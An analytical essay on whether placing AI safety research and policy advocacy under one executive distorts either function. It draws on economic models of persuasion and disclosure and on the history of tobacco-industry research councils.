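# Whether Combining Safety Research and Policy Advocacy in One Role at an AI Lab Distorts Either

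## What it means to combine safety research and policy advocacy, and how distortion would show

AI companies employ researchers to test their models for danger and other staff to argue their case to governments. Some companies have put both groups under one executive. That executive might learn from a test one morning that a new model can break into a hospital's network without human help, then spend the afternoon with legislators drafting a bill about such models. The executive could tell them the full result, allude to it, or say nothing until the researchers have repeated the test. When the researchers next ask what to test, the executive will remember what worried the legislators.

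Combining the two functions distorts research if pressure from advocacy changes what researchers study or report, and it distorts advocacy if pressure from research changes what the company argues for. Nobody can directly observe what people would have studied, reported or argued without that pressure, which causes most of the difficulty in studying distortion.

### The two functions and who uses their output

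Safety research is technical or social-scientific work that finds out what harm an AI system can do and how to prevent it. Some of it is done by a red team, a group that tries to make a system do harm. The group might try to talk a model past its refusals, or give it a simulated company network to attack. Economists who measure a model's effect on jobs are also doing safety research in this broad sense. Managers at the company are the first to use the results, when they decide whether to release a model and with which precautions. They often consult a safety framework, the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The findings then go to people outside the company. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, a web page about the red team at the company behind the Claude models, describes researchers who turn technical findings into evidence for "decision-makers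 in national security, policy, and industry".

Policy advocacy is work to persuade lawmakers, officials or the public to adopt or reject particular rules. It covers far more than safety. When Anthropic announced an expansion of its policy team in March 2026, the areas in which it said it had "defined priorities and perspectives" included infrastructure investment, export controls and energy costs for ratepayers, as well as model safety and transparency. An advocate starts from a position and succeeds when others adopt it, whereas a researcher is supposed to report the result whatever it is.

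### Why governments depend on the companies' own findings

Possible distortion matters more to officials because they cannot check a lab's results themselves. An official who doubts a car maker's crash figures can buy the car and crash it, but an unreleased AI model is not for sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks and their management, lists information that developers have and outsiders often lack: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the scores on internal tests. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, and building a comparable system to check a claim would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in the law: regulators cannot demand facts about a model's abilities and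 computing power until they establish that a statute covers the model, but they need those facts to establish that it does.

Energy companies are a precedent for what can go wrong. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they understood how their products affected the climate but did not fully share what they knew with policymakers.

SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and send the state's emergency office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' digest of the bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as one in which companies design the risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the claims.

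Outside checks on what labs say about their models are limited. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it would evaluate models before their release. It had less than $15 million a year and a staff of roughly 30, according to a CNN story that KEYT carried. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed. Five months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the government's testers, by then under a new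 name, were reporting informally to an office of the White House. So a lawmaker who wants to know what the newest model can do will mostly hear it from the company that built it, and the government's testers, one of the alternatives, also have a problem with whom they report to.

### The combined role and the common superior

A combined role is a post whose holder directs both safety research and policy advocacy. Anthropic had one in September 2025, when *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reported that its red team was part of the policy division. More generally, every company has a common superior, the lowest-ranking executive to whom both functions report. Where research and policy are separate departments, the common superior may be the chief executive. Companies differ only in how senior this person is.

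The level at which research and policy meet could matter because it affects who knows about a disagreement. Suppose the head of research wants to publish a result and the head of policy wants to wait until after a vote. If they meet only at the chief executive, each has to argue the case aloud, and at least three senior people know they disagreed. A single executive in a combined role can settle the matter alone, perhaps without noticing the conflict. But the chief executive isn't neutral, because he or she also answers for sales and fundraising, whereas a head of policy who must face the same officials next year has some reason to be accurate with them. The organisation chart alone is not enough to determine which of these effects is stronger, and economists have built formal models of the choice between such arrangements.

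Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. This is her expert judgement, and nobody has measured the effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar complaint about government. It objects to a presidential order under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for a sensitive class of models and decides which models meet it, with no outsider in a position to catch errors.

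Formally separating research from policy does not keep researchers out of politics. In its March 2026 reorganisation, Anthropic put the red team in a new research institute and gave public policy a different head. In July the red team's leader, Logan Graham, publicly called for safety standards across the industry (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*). A firewall, meaning a rule or reporting line that stops one department from directing or editing another's work, would not have prevented this, because Graham did not need direction from another department to do it.

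### Five points at which research can bend

Even if no one falsifies a number, pressure can affect which questions researchers choose, how they design tests, whether they publish, and the wording and timing of what they publish.

Distortion can begin with the choice of research question, where it is hardest to detect because a study that nobody ran leaves no record. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects that food companies sponsored. Forty per cent of them looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 per cent at highly processed food. The exercise research may have been perfectly good, but it did not examine the sponsors' products. Similarly, an AI company executive facing a bill on job losses might prefer research on cyber attacks that year. Sometimes companies steer research more directly. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor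 and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, recount allegations by four employees of Meta, the owner of Facebook, that company lawyers advised researchers against collecting sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual-reality headsets.

Study design gives researchers more room to influence results than outsiders tend to assume. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the outcome of a red-team exercise depends heavily on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model may use. A team with two days and no tools will find fewer flaws than a team with two months, so the same model will look safer. The choice of statistical threshold can also change a study's conclusion. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two pieces of research on Facebook. One, on benefits to well-being,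 counted a result as real if chance alone would produce it less than 10 per cent of the time. The other, on the 2020 US election, found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 per cent less. Chance alone would produce that result 1.5 per cent of the time, but the figure rose to 7.6 per cent after a correction for the number of effects tested, and the researchers called the result not significant. Even after the correction, it would have met the threshold used in the well-being research. Such corrections are good practice when a study tests many effects, so the stricter standard need not reflect bad intent, but it is a problem that the research on Facebook's benefits was held to a looser one.

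Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show. In one paper, Facebook employees reported that banning several key accounts had reduced hate speech. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who discuss the paper, know of no published research by the company on measures that failed, so an outsider cannot tell whether the ban was the first measure Facebook tried or the first that worked.

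Even when a lab publishes every result, it can mislead readers through spin, which is wording that makes accurate results suggest more or less than they support. If a model completes three of ten simulated break-ins, the lab could truthfully write that the model "can carry out network intrusions" or that it "fails most intrusion tests", and a legislator might vote differently depending on which description they read.

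A result published the week before a vote can influence the vote, unlike the same result published a month after it. Late disclosure can also undermine an otherwise open study. During the 2020 election research, Meta ran 63 temporary measures that reduced how much harmful content users saw. The journal's reviewers and editors did not know this when they judged the work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

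### Two directions of bias

A cigarette maker had nothing to gain from evidence that cigarettes kill. An AI company may gain by understating danger or by overstating it.

The familiar reason to understate risks is that frightening results lead to rules, which cost money and slow work down. The reasons to overstate them are less obvious. One is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they regulate. For example, a large company can afford a testing requirement that would put a smaller rival out of business. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler, who considered capture the normal case, and adds that it is more likely where technology moves fast and the industry knows much more than its regulators. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of scaring lawmakers to achieve regulatory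 capture; Amodei called the accusation "an outrageous lie", as Goldman reports. The rules themselves don't show who is right, since someone who sincerely feared the technology might support the same ones.

The other reason is advertising, since a model that can find software flaws that experts missed is both a hazard and a product that many firms would like to buy. Wendy Anderson, a defence-technology executive, told Goldman that companies which put safety at the centre of their strategy help shape the rules, and that trust determines who gets the most valuable deployments.

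Both pulls can operate in one company at once. It could say a lot about catastrophes that future models might cause and little about what its present chatbot does to lonely teenagers. This weakens a rule of thumb that works well elsewhere, that an admission against one's own interest is probably true. When an AI company announces that its model is dangerous, the admission may not be against its interest.

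### How research can bend advocacy

Research can also influence policy advocacy. People argue most readily for what they can measure, and an executive whose team measures how much AI helps with biological weapons has data on that risk to present. The company's proposals may omit harms that no in-house team studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that existing safety frameworks concentrate on a subset of risks and give less emphasis to others, such as unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. That pattern is consistent with policy following in-house measurement, but equally consistent with staff sincerely thinking that catastrophic risks matter most and choosing both the research and the policy for that reason.

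Public comments on proposed rules show roughly how much companies rely on their own research. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments to US agencies on AI. Universities cited themselves the most, with their own work making up 40 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. But 64 per cent of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities. Just 38 organisations, including companies and civil society groups, produced more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators by flooding them with technical information. They did not look at who reports to whom, and companies also have less public ways to reach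 regulators.

Combining the roles may also weaken advocacy. Researchers need universities, outside testers and officials to believe them, and a fierce lobbying campaign under the same executive could damage that trust. To protect the researchers' credibility, the executive might decline to oppose a bad bill or to back a strict one. The company would then be arguing for less than it believes, which would also be a distortion, though few people would complain about it.

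### What evidence could show distortion

Internal documents are the best evidence because they can record both a change and the reason for it. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* examines industry-funded research on second-hand smoke, and reports that millions of pages of internal files made it possible to see how companies developed results to support their advocacy. Such files usually come out through lawsuits or leaks, often decades late. Leaks also overrepresent misconduct, since people seldom leak documents that show good behavior.

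Independent replication can come sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that pre-release tests by CAISI and its British counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed. But replication cannot reveal which questions the company avoided, because it only checks answers to questions someone has already asked. Nor does a mismatch between results prove bias, because researchers doubt whether red-teaming gives reproducible results even when done honestly.

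Anyone can compare what a company tells different audiences. If it describes a model's hacking ability as limited in its technical report, alarming in its testimony and unmatched on its sales pages, at least one of the three descriptions needs explaining. Differences of emphasis are normal, so the comparison has to concern the same model and the same result.

When a reorganisation changes the manager shared by safety research and policy advocacy, researchers can compare the same company before and after. Anthropic's move of its red team in 2026 is one such case. However, models, laws and competitors change in the same months, which makes the effect of the reorganisation hard to isolate, and one company provides only one such comparison.

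### Telling the reporting line from the sponsorship effect

All four kinds of evidence share the difficulty that research paid for by an interested company tends to favour that company, whatever its internal structure. This sponsorship effect is large. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* found that studies of common drinks were about four to eight times more likely to favour the sponsor when industry had paid for all of the work than when it had paid for none. Bero and Grundy, in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, add that the bias remains after accounting for flaws in method, so it must come from elsewhere, perhaps from how the question is framed or from incomplete reporting. A company that studies its own product is both sponsor and researcher. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the same pressure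 inside AI companies, where safety teams may have to narrow a test or approve a model early to meet a launch date, whether or not a lobbyist is involved.

Suppose a company with separate departments withholds three of every ten unfavourable results, and an otherwise identical company with a combined role withholds four. The combined role explains only one of the four, because the company would have withheld the other three anyway. If the second company withheld only two, the combined role would have reduced withholding.

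AI companies differ in more than whether they combine the two roles, and they choose their own structures. A company that already wants to publicise danger may put its testers under the head of policy for that reason, and its alarming reports would then reflect that wish rather than the structure. The strongest evidence would be a record of someone on the policy side changing a study, compared with a similar company where nobody in that position could. Without such evidence, even a large statistical difference leaves the cause uncertain. The articles in the study of drinks, for example, varied too much in approach to yield meaningful information about what had caused the gap.

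## What economic theory predicts when the tester is also the persuader

Few internal records from AI companies are available, so this section considers what a combined role should do in theory. Economists have written about the elements of such a role since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, prosecutors and schoolteachers in mind. Their models differ on whether the tester and the persuader should be different people, depending on assumptions that one can check against a real lab.

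### Choosing the test

A company can get its way more often than the facts warrant by choosing which test to run, even if it never lies or hides a result and the official it faces knows exactly what it wants. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

A judge and a prosecutor both initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report everything his investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge acquits everyone if he investigates nothing, and convicts 30 defendants in every 100 if his investigation is perfect.

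He does best with an investigation that is less accurate on purpose. It flags every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that makes 30 guilty and 30 innocent people with a flag against them. The judge knows all this and applies Bayes' rule:

P(guilty | flag) = (1 × 0.3) / (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough, so she convicts 60 people in 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor has filed no false reports. If he flagged any more innocent people, the probability that a flagged person is guilty would drop below 0.5 and she would convict nobody.

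The method works because the judge convicts whenever her belief in a defendant's guilt reaches a threshold. For the 40 defendants without a flag, her belief falls from 0.3 to zero, but this doesn't hurt the prosecutor, since the judge was going to acquit them anyway. The investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate overall. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases (40 acquittals and 30 convictions), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

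A lab that tests its own models can be in the same position as the prosecutor. Suppose officials think there is a 0.3 chance that a new model can carry out serious cyber attacks, and they will restrict it if the chance reaches 0.5. A lab that wants the restriction would choose a test that catches every dangerous model but also flags many harmless ones, for instance by giving the model generous hints and a target network full of old software. A lab that opposes the restriction should run no test, because officials are already doing what it wants. If officials start from 0.7 instead, the lab that wants the restriction should run no test. The lab that opposes it now wants a test that, out of every 100 models, clears all 30 harmless ones and 30 of the 70 dangerous ones. A short test with few tools might do that, and the lab could truthfully state in its technical report that the model passed.

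All this assumes that the official knows how often the test errs and that the lab cannot bury the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow think these assumptions are a fair approximation where the decision to run a study is public and others can verify the results, as with drug trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients. The assumptions fit most red-team exercises poorly, since even the people running them may not know the error rates. But Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with less power to commit can't do better against a rational audience. So 60 convictions in 100 is a ceiling if the judge reasons correctly, but no such limit applies if the judge is credulous.

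The result changes when the decision is a matter of degree. In the same paper, a lobbyist faces a politician who can set a policy anywhere between 0 and 1 and who wants whatever is best for society. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy, with weight α, and a fixed target that suits his clients, with weight 1 − α. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one they want. The lobbyist does best to commission a study that reveals everything if α is above one half, and no study if it is below. This holds however extreme the fixed target is, and a slanted study is never the uniquely best choice.

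As Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, this is hard to reconcile with the sponsorship effect. They suggest that if industries do pay for slanted studies, the audience may not be fully rational, lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or the payoffs may differ from those in the example. The last possibility seems quite relevant to AI, because safety frameworks, and bills modelled on them, tend to depend on whether a model has crossed some threshold. That makes them more like the courtroom example than the sliding-scale one.

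In these models, the party that chooses the test also benefits from the verdict. This applies to an executive in a combined role, and equally to a chief executive who can tell a separate research department what to test. A firewall removes the incentive to choose a favorable test only if the people choosing it don't care about the verdict.

### Choosing which results to show

Now suppose the company can withhold results. Its red team runs a noisy test several times, the results scatter around the true value in a bell curve, and the company publishes only the highest. On average, the highest of five results lies about 1.16 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of twenty about 1.87. If the model's true success rate at break-ins is 40 per cent and the runs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the published figure will average 52 per cent with five runs and 59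 per cent with twenty. A company that wanted to reassure people could publish the lowest result instead, which would average 28 per cent with five runs and 21 per cent with twenty. The company has the same choice if it varies the prompts, scoring rules or versions of the model instead of repeating one test.

A reader who knows there were twenty runs can subtract the 1.87. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a similar case, in which a salesman has many facts about his product but the buyer has time for only a few. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst he heard. Both are acting sensibly, and the buyer isn't fooled. But a reader who has the number of runs wrong will subtract the wrong amount. If he believes there were five runs when there were twenty, he will subtract 1.16, and his estimate will still be about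 0.7 standard deviations too high.

In theory, hiding a result altogether is difficult. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. He can't lie, and buyers know that he has counted them. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because if he had seven he would have said so. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what he has told them, so he may as well disclose the exact number. Economists call this unravelling. By the same reasoning, if officials know that a lab has measured its model's hacking ability and wants to reassure them, they can infer roughly what the result was from its refusal to publish.

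The argument fails if the audience isn't sure that a result exists. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) lists buyers knowing when sellers are withholding as a key assumption. Milgrom also acknowledged that his buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and he left the alternative for others to explore. Without that assumption, a sender with bad news can hide among those who have no news, as *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) describes.

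A lab gains more from withholding bad results when officials don't know which models it has tested. Suppose that 30 per cent of models are dangerous, and that a lab accurately tests half of its models but publishes only reassuring results. The lab then publishes nothing about the 50 per cent of models it did not test and the 15 per cent it tested and found dangerous. All the dangerous models are in this group, so the chance that a model in it is dangerous is 0.30 / 0.65, or 46 per cent. If officials knew that the lab had tested a model and published nothing, they would put the chance at 100 per cent. The lab benefits from that difference, so whether a test took place matters almost as much as its result.

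Unravelling also needs an audience that is suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested unravelling on 324 people in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. The sender earned more for a higher guess and the receiver for a more accurate one. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95 per cent of those with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a 2 stayed silent, which earned them more because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing.

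Forty-five rounds of practice did not correct this, and neither did swapping roles or telling players how often senders had disclosed each number. Play reached the predicted outcome only when receivers learned the true number after every round. Officials seldom get feedback like that. They may never find out what a test missing from a safety report would have shown, and they may read only a few such reports a year.

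Finally, the audience has to know which results the sender would regard as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how keeping quiet can be the safest policy for a company that is unsure what its audience prefers. *No news is good news* concludes that the market rewards silence when the risk of lawsuits leads investors to expect companies to disclose bad news. The need to know the sender's preference may be the theory's most serious gap for an AI company, which can gain from looking either dangerous or harmless. An official who can't tell which result the company hoped for can't infer much from its silence.

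### One person with two jobs

The models so far treat the company as a single decision-maker. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, instead model an employee who divides limited attention among several tasks. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers would work harder on the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom think the opponents who preferred a fixed salary had a point, because strongly rewarding one task can do more harm than good when another important task is hard to measure.

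They derive how strong a reward should be. In a version with a single main task, the best commission rate b satisfies

b = p / (1 + rσ² / (dt/db))

where p is the value of a unit of the employee's effort, r is the employee's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and dt/db is how much extra effort a higher commission brings. The best commission is higher for an employee who responds strongly to it, and it shrinks towards zero as the noise grows. The employer then has to find some other way to get the work done, and one option is to remove whatever competes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should restrict side activities most tightly where the main job is hardest to measure, and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this. A ban on lobbying by safety researchers would be a rule of that kind.

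The employer can also change how the work is divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when many small tasks are split between two equally able employees, each task should belong to only one of them. If the two are to put in different amounts of effort, one should get all the tasks that are hardest to monitor and the other all the easiest. The employer can then give the second employee strong incentives without drawing anyone away from the work that is hard to monitor.

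An executive who runs both research and policy has the teacher's problem. It is easy to see that a committee adopted the company's amendment, but a good year of safety research might end in a null result, and nobody sees the dangers the team never looked for. The executive will probably give the amendment more attention, even without meaning to neglect the research. Policy work could suffer instead if the company judges the executive by the number of papers published, since papers are easy to count and it is hard to know which of forty lobbyists changed a senator's mind. Under the model, separate jobs are better in either case, so long as one task is much easier to measure than the other.

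Holmstrom and Milgrom also deliberately left complementarities out of their model. These are cases where doing one task makes a person better at another. Without them there is hardly any reason to combine two jobs, so the model can't settle whether a lab should combine safety research and policy advocacy.

### Two advocates against one neutral investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that neutral people may not look very hard for evidence, which is a reason to doubt that research should go to them.

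In a simplified version of their argument, a minister can tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for tightening, for loosening, for both or for neither. Searching for either kind takes an investigator effort worth K and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the rule stays. The minister can't observe the investigator's effort, so she pays according to what she decides.

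Suppose the minister hires one neutral investigator and pays him if the rule changes. With one search, he has a 30 per cent chance of being paid. With two, he is paid only if exactly one succeeds, a chance of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 per cent. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because it may cancel out the first. To make it worthwhile, she has to offer at least K / 0.12, or about 8.3K, which brings her expected bill to at least 3.5K for work that cost him 2K. If he found evidence on both sides, he would also be tempted to hide some of it.

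Hiring two advocates costs less. Each searches one side and is paid only if the rule moves that way, which has a 21 per cent chance of happening. A reward of K / 0.21 is therefore enough, so each expects to receive K and the total is 2K. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no payment of this sort could induce the neutral investigator to search both sides, but the advocates would still search theirs.

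Other models have mostly favoured partisans too. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two opposed parties. It finds the second procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. *Partisan Advocates* removes a rather artificial feature of the original argument by letting the decision maker pay directly for information, and still finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones.

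Opposition has limits as a remedy because it makes silence harder to interpret (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026, *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*). Suppose a question has even odds, and a group finds the answer 60 per cent of the time but reveals it only if it supports strict rules. If that group is alone, its silence lowers the official's belief that strict rules are right from 50 to about 29 per cent, so it has a strong reason to look for evidence. If an opposing group works equally hard, silence from both leaves the belief at 50 per cent. Each group then loses less by staying ignorant, and both do less research. Cross-examination isn't a reliable remedy either, since Fluet and Lanzi find in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* that it makes a court's decisions worse without proper safeguards.

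The advantage of using advocates depends on having two opposing ones with comparable access to the evidence, so none of this supports the combined role by itself. A researcher who works for a head of policy has no counterpart. Civil society groups and rival labs might want the opposite answer, but they can't run tests on an unreleased model. A company could set up the contest internally by having one team try to prove a model dangerous, as a red team already does. Another team would try to prove it safe, and a superior would have to decide between them.

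### What combining the roles could add

The best case for a combined role rests on complementarities that Holmstrom and Milgrom left out. Testing a model teaches a person things that are useful when talking to legislators, and vice versa. An executive who has watched a red team work can answer a technical question immediately, with its caveats, while a lobbyist would have to ask a colleague and pass on a summary. The executive might also learn that legislators are about to regulate something nobody has tested, and start a study in time.

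Running the research could also change what the executive wants. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying example, the lobbyist's best strategy depends on α, the weight the lobbyist gives to the policy that is actually best. If daily contact with the findings raised the executive's α from 0.4 to 0.6, the best strategy would change from commissioning no study to revealing everything. Nobody has measured whether such contact raises α. The opposite could easily happen, with researchers gradually adopting the lobbyists' priorities.

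Researchers in a company also need someone to defend their budget when a product is late. A head of policy whose standing with officials in Washington or Brussels depends on good evidence has a reason to do that, and may have more influence with the chief executive than a head of research would. But this protection probably extends only to research the head of policy finds useful, and a study that embarrasses the company in front of those officials might not get it.

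Not all writers on science advice want research and advocacy kept apart. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *The Honest Broker* (2007), distinguishes issue advocates, who use science to argue for one option, from honest brokers, who set out a range of options and what the evidence implies for each. He considers both legitimate but objects to stealth advocates, who push one option while claiming only to report the science. By that standard, a policy chief who openly runs the testing may mislead people less than a supposedly independent institute whose findings always suit its owner.

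David Guston, a scholar of science policy, used the term boundary organisations for bodies that stand between science and politics. These bodies involve people from both sides, as well as professionals who mediate between them, and are accountable to each side separately. An executive in a combined role does the mediator's work but answers only to the company. Guston's idea therefore supports having a mediator, but gives much less support to putting that mediator in charge of both sides.

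### What one should observe

If labs behave like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, their testing errors should lean in one direction. The judge in that example never acquits a guilty defendant but sometimes convicts an innocent one. Likewise, a lab campaigning for a rule should almost never clear a model that outside testers later find dangerous, but should quite often raise the alarm over models that they find harmless. A lab campaigning against the rule should show the reverse pattern, whereas honest incompetence would produce errors in both directions. The lean should be clearest in tests that inform a yes-or-no decision. Any company with a stake in the rule has this incentive, whether or not it combines the two roles, so the lean is evidence that the combined role distorts testing only if it changes when the testers start reporting to someone else.

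If labs report selectively, repeating their tests should produce less extreme results than the published ones, and the gap should be largest where a lab had many runs to choose from. We should also expect labs to disclose more about tests that outsiders know took place, such as those promised in a safety framework, than about tests outsiders don't know about.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model applies more directly to who reports to whom. After the two functions merge, the executive's time, and later the hiring, should shift towards work the company's leaders can measure. Long studies with uncertain results should be the first to lose time and staff, and should regain them if the functions separate again.

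Dewatripont and Tirole's work suggests that evidence will accumulate on whichever side of a question someone with access wanted to investigate. For example, a lab whose policy chief favours strict rules might produce a lot of research on how its models could damage a power grid, but little on whether cheap defences would stop them.

Supporters of the combined role should be able to show that findings reach testimony sooner and with fewer caveats lost. They should also be able to name cases where an unwelcome result changed the company's position on a bill.

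## Tobacco research run alongside public relations, 1954 to 1998

Lawsuits against American cigarette makers exposed internal records of a kind that few people have seen from an AI company. The records cover more than forty years in which the industry paid for research through one organisation and lobbied through another, while the same company heads and lawyers oversaw both. They show what formally separating research from lobbying can achieve under shared leadership.

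Many of the records appear in one court document, Mark Gehan's *Report of Special Master*. Minnesota and a health insurer had sued the industry, and the judge had to decide whether the companies could keep their lawyers' papers secret. Gehan reported to him on the question after hearings in July 1997, setting out the plaintiffs' evidence and then the companies' reply, which is stronger than the industry's reputation would suggest.

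### A research council and a lobbying institute

By late 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies responded by hiring Hill and Knowlton, an influential public relations firm, as the historian Allan Brandt describes in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John Hill, convinced the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

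On January 4, 1954, all the major cigarette manufacturers except Liggett published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in many newspapers. They disputed the theory linking smoking to lung cancer and said they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. A nationally known scientist would run the committee, and a board of scientists with no stake in the industry would advise him.

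The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. The companies had also founded the Tobacco Institute in 1958 to lobby and to put out good news about tobacco.

On paper, the council's grant decisions were independent of the cigarette companies. Members of its Scientific Advisory Board came from universities such as Harvard and Stanford, and they scored and ranked applications much as other funders do. The council's own scientists then made the awards, following the ranking closely. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, had been president of the University of Michigan. The council's board of directors consisted of cigarette company representatives, but the companies denied taking any part in grant decisions.

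The public relations firm Hill and Knowlton was harder to keep separate from the research. According to a 1960s information sheet from the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson, the firm was so involved in the research committee's affairs that a proper separation of functions was "virtually impossible". Karen Miller's 1999 history of the firm cites the sheet, and the website The Parrot and the Igloo quotes that history.

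### What the scientific board protected

The grants paid for real science. By 1996 the council had given about $282 million to more than 1,500 projects by some 1,100 scientists, three of them Nobel Prize winners. Its grants and research contracts produced about 6,100 publications. Some linked smoking to lung cancer and emphysema, or supported the view that cigarettes are addictive. The Surgeon General's reports on smoking cited more than 250 of the 6,100.

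Gehan found no evidence that the council had ever stopped one of these scientists from publishing, or that any of them had falsified data. Vincent Lisanti, who worked for the council for thirty years and attended more than 90 board meetings, swore in an affidavit that he did not believe the board had ever rejected an application because the results might hurt the industry. The council had paid Lisanti's salary, so his testimony is weaker evidence than the publication record. But Gehan thought affidavits like Lisanti's rebutted at least some of what the plaintiffs had inferred about the grants.

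The industry's own people complained more about the choice of topics. British tobacco scientists who toured American companies in 1958 heard at Liggett that almost none of the projects the board supported were directly related to smoking and lung cancer. In 1967, Liggett's research director wrote that most of the council's projects had "only a peripheral connection to tobacco use". Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes the law firm Covington and Burling as saying in 1963 that most of the research was broad and basic, and not designed to test the case against cigarettes.

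The companies countered with Emanuel Rubin, a professor of pathology who had reviewed the grants and called the research excellent and relevant. Both sides could be right, because a study of how a healthy cell becomes cancerous is relevant to lung cancer but may reveal little about whether cigarettes cause it.

The firewall also had at least one gap. From 1978 to 1982 the council's lawyers reviewed grant proposals on how nicotine affects the central nervous system, a subject that bears directly on addiction. In affidavits, the companies attributed this to concerns about antitrust law, which restricts joint action by competitors. In 1978 the chairman of the advisory board, Sheldon Sommers, complained that he couldn't understand the legal advice he was getting, and suggested renaming the body the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". Sommers, who stayed on the board until 1989,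 testified at a trial in 1988 that he would have resigned if he had seen the companies playing a role in approving grants.

### The lawyers' special projects

From about 1966 to 1990 the council ran a second programme, called special projects. The companies' litigation lawyers chose these studies to support the industry's position in court, before legislators and with regulators. The programme had a separate budget and the advisory board never saw the proposals, although the council's scientific director had to certify that each had scientific merit. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged in a court filing that six cigarette makers had approved the lawyers' recommendations.

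The researchers worked at institutions such as Harvard Medical School, and several swore that nobody had interfered. One estimated that his project had led to 15 articles and 17 abstracts. Gehan found no evidence of false results or restrictions on publication, but did find that the lawyers decided which projects to fund and which to continue. This is very close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor who reports everything his investigation finds but decides what to investigate.

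Readers had little chance of taking into account that lawyers had chosen some of the studies. Publications from those studies were supposed to carry the words "Special Project" next to the council's name, but Gehan saw no evidence that the phrase helped anyone distinguish them from studies the board had chosen.

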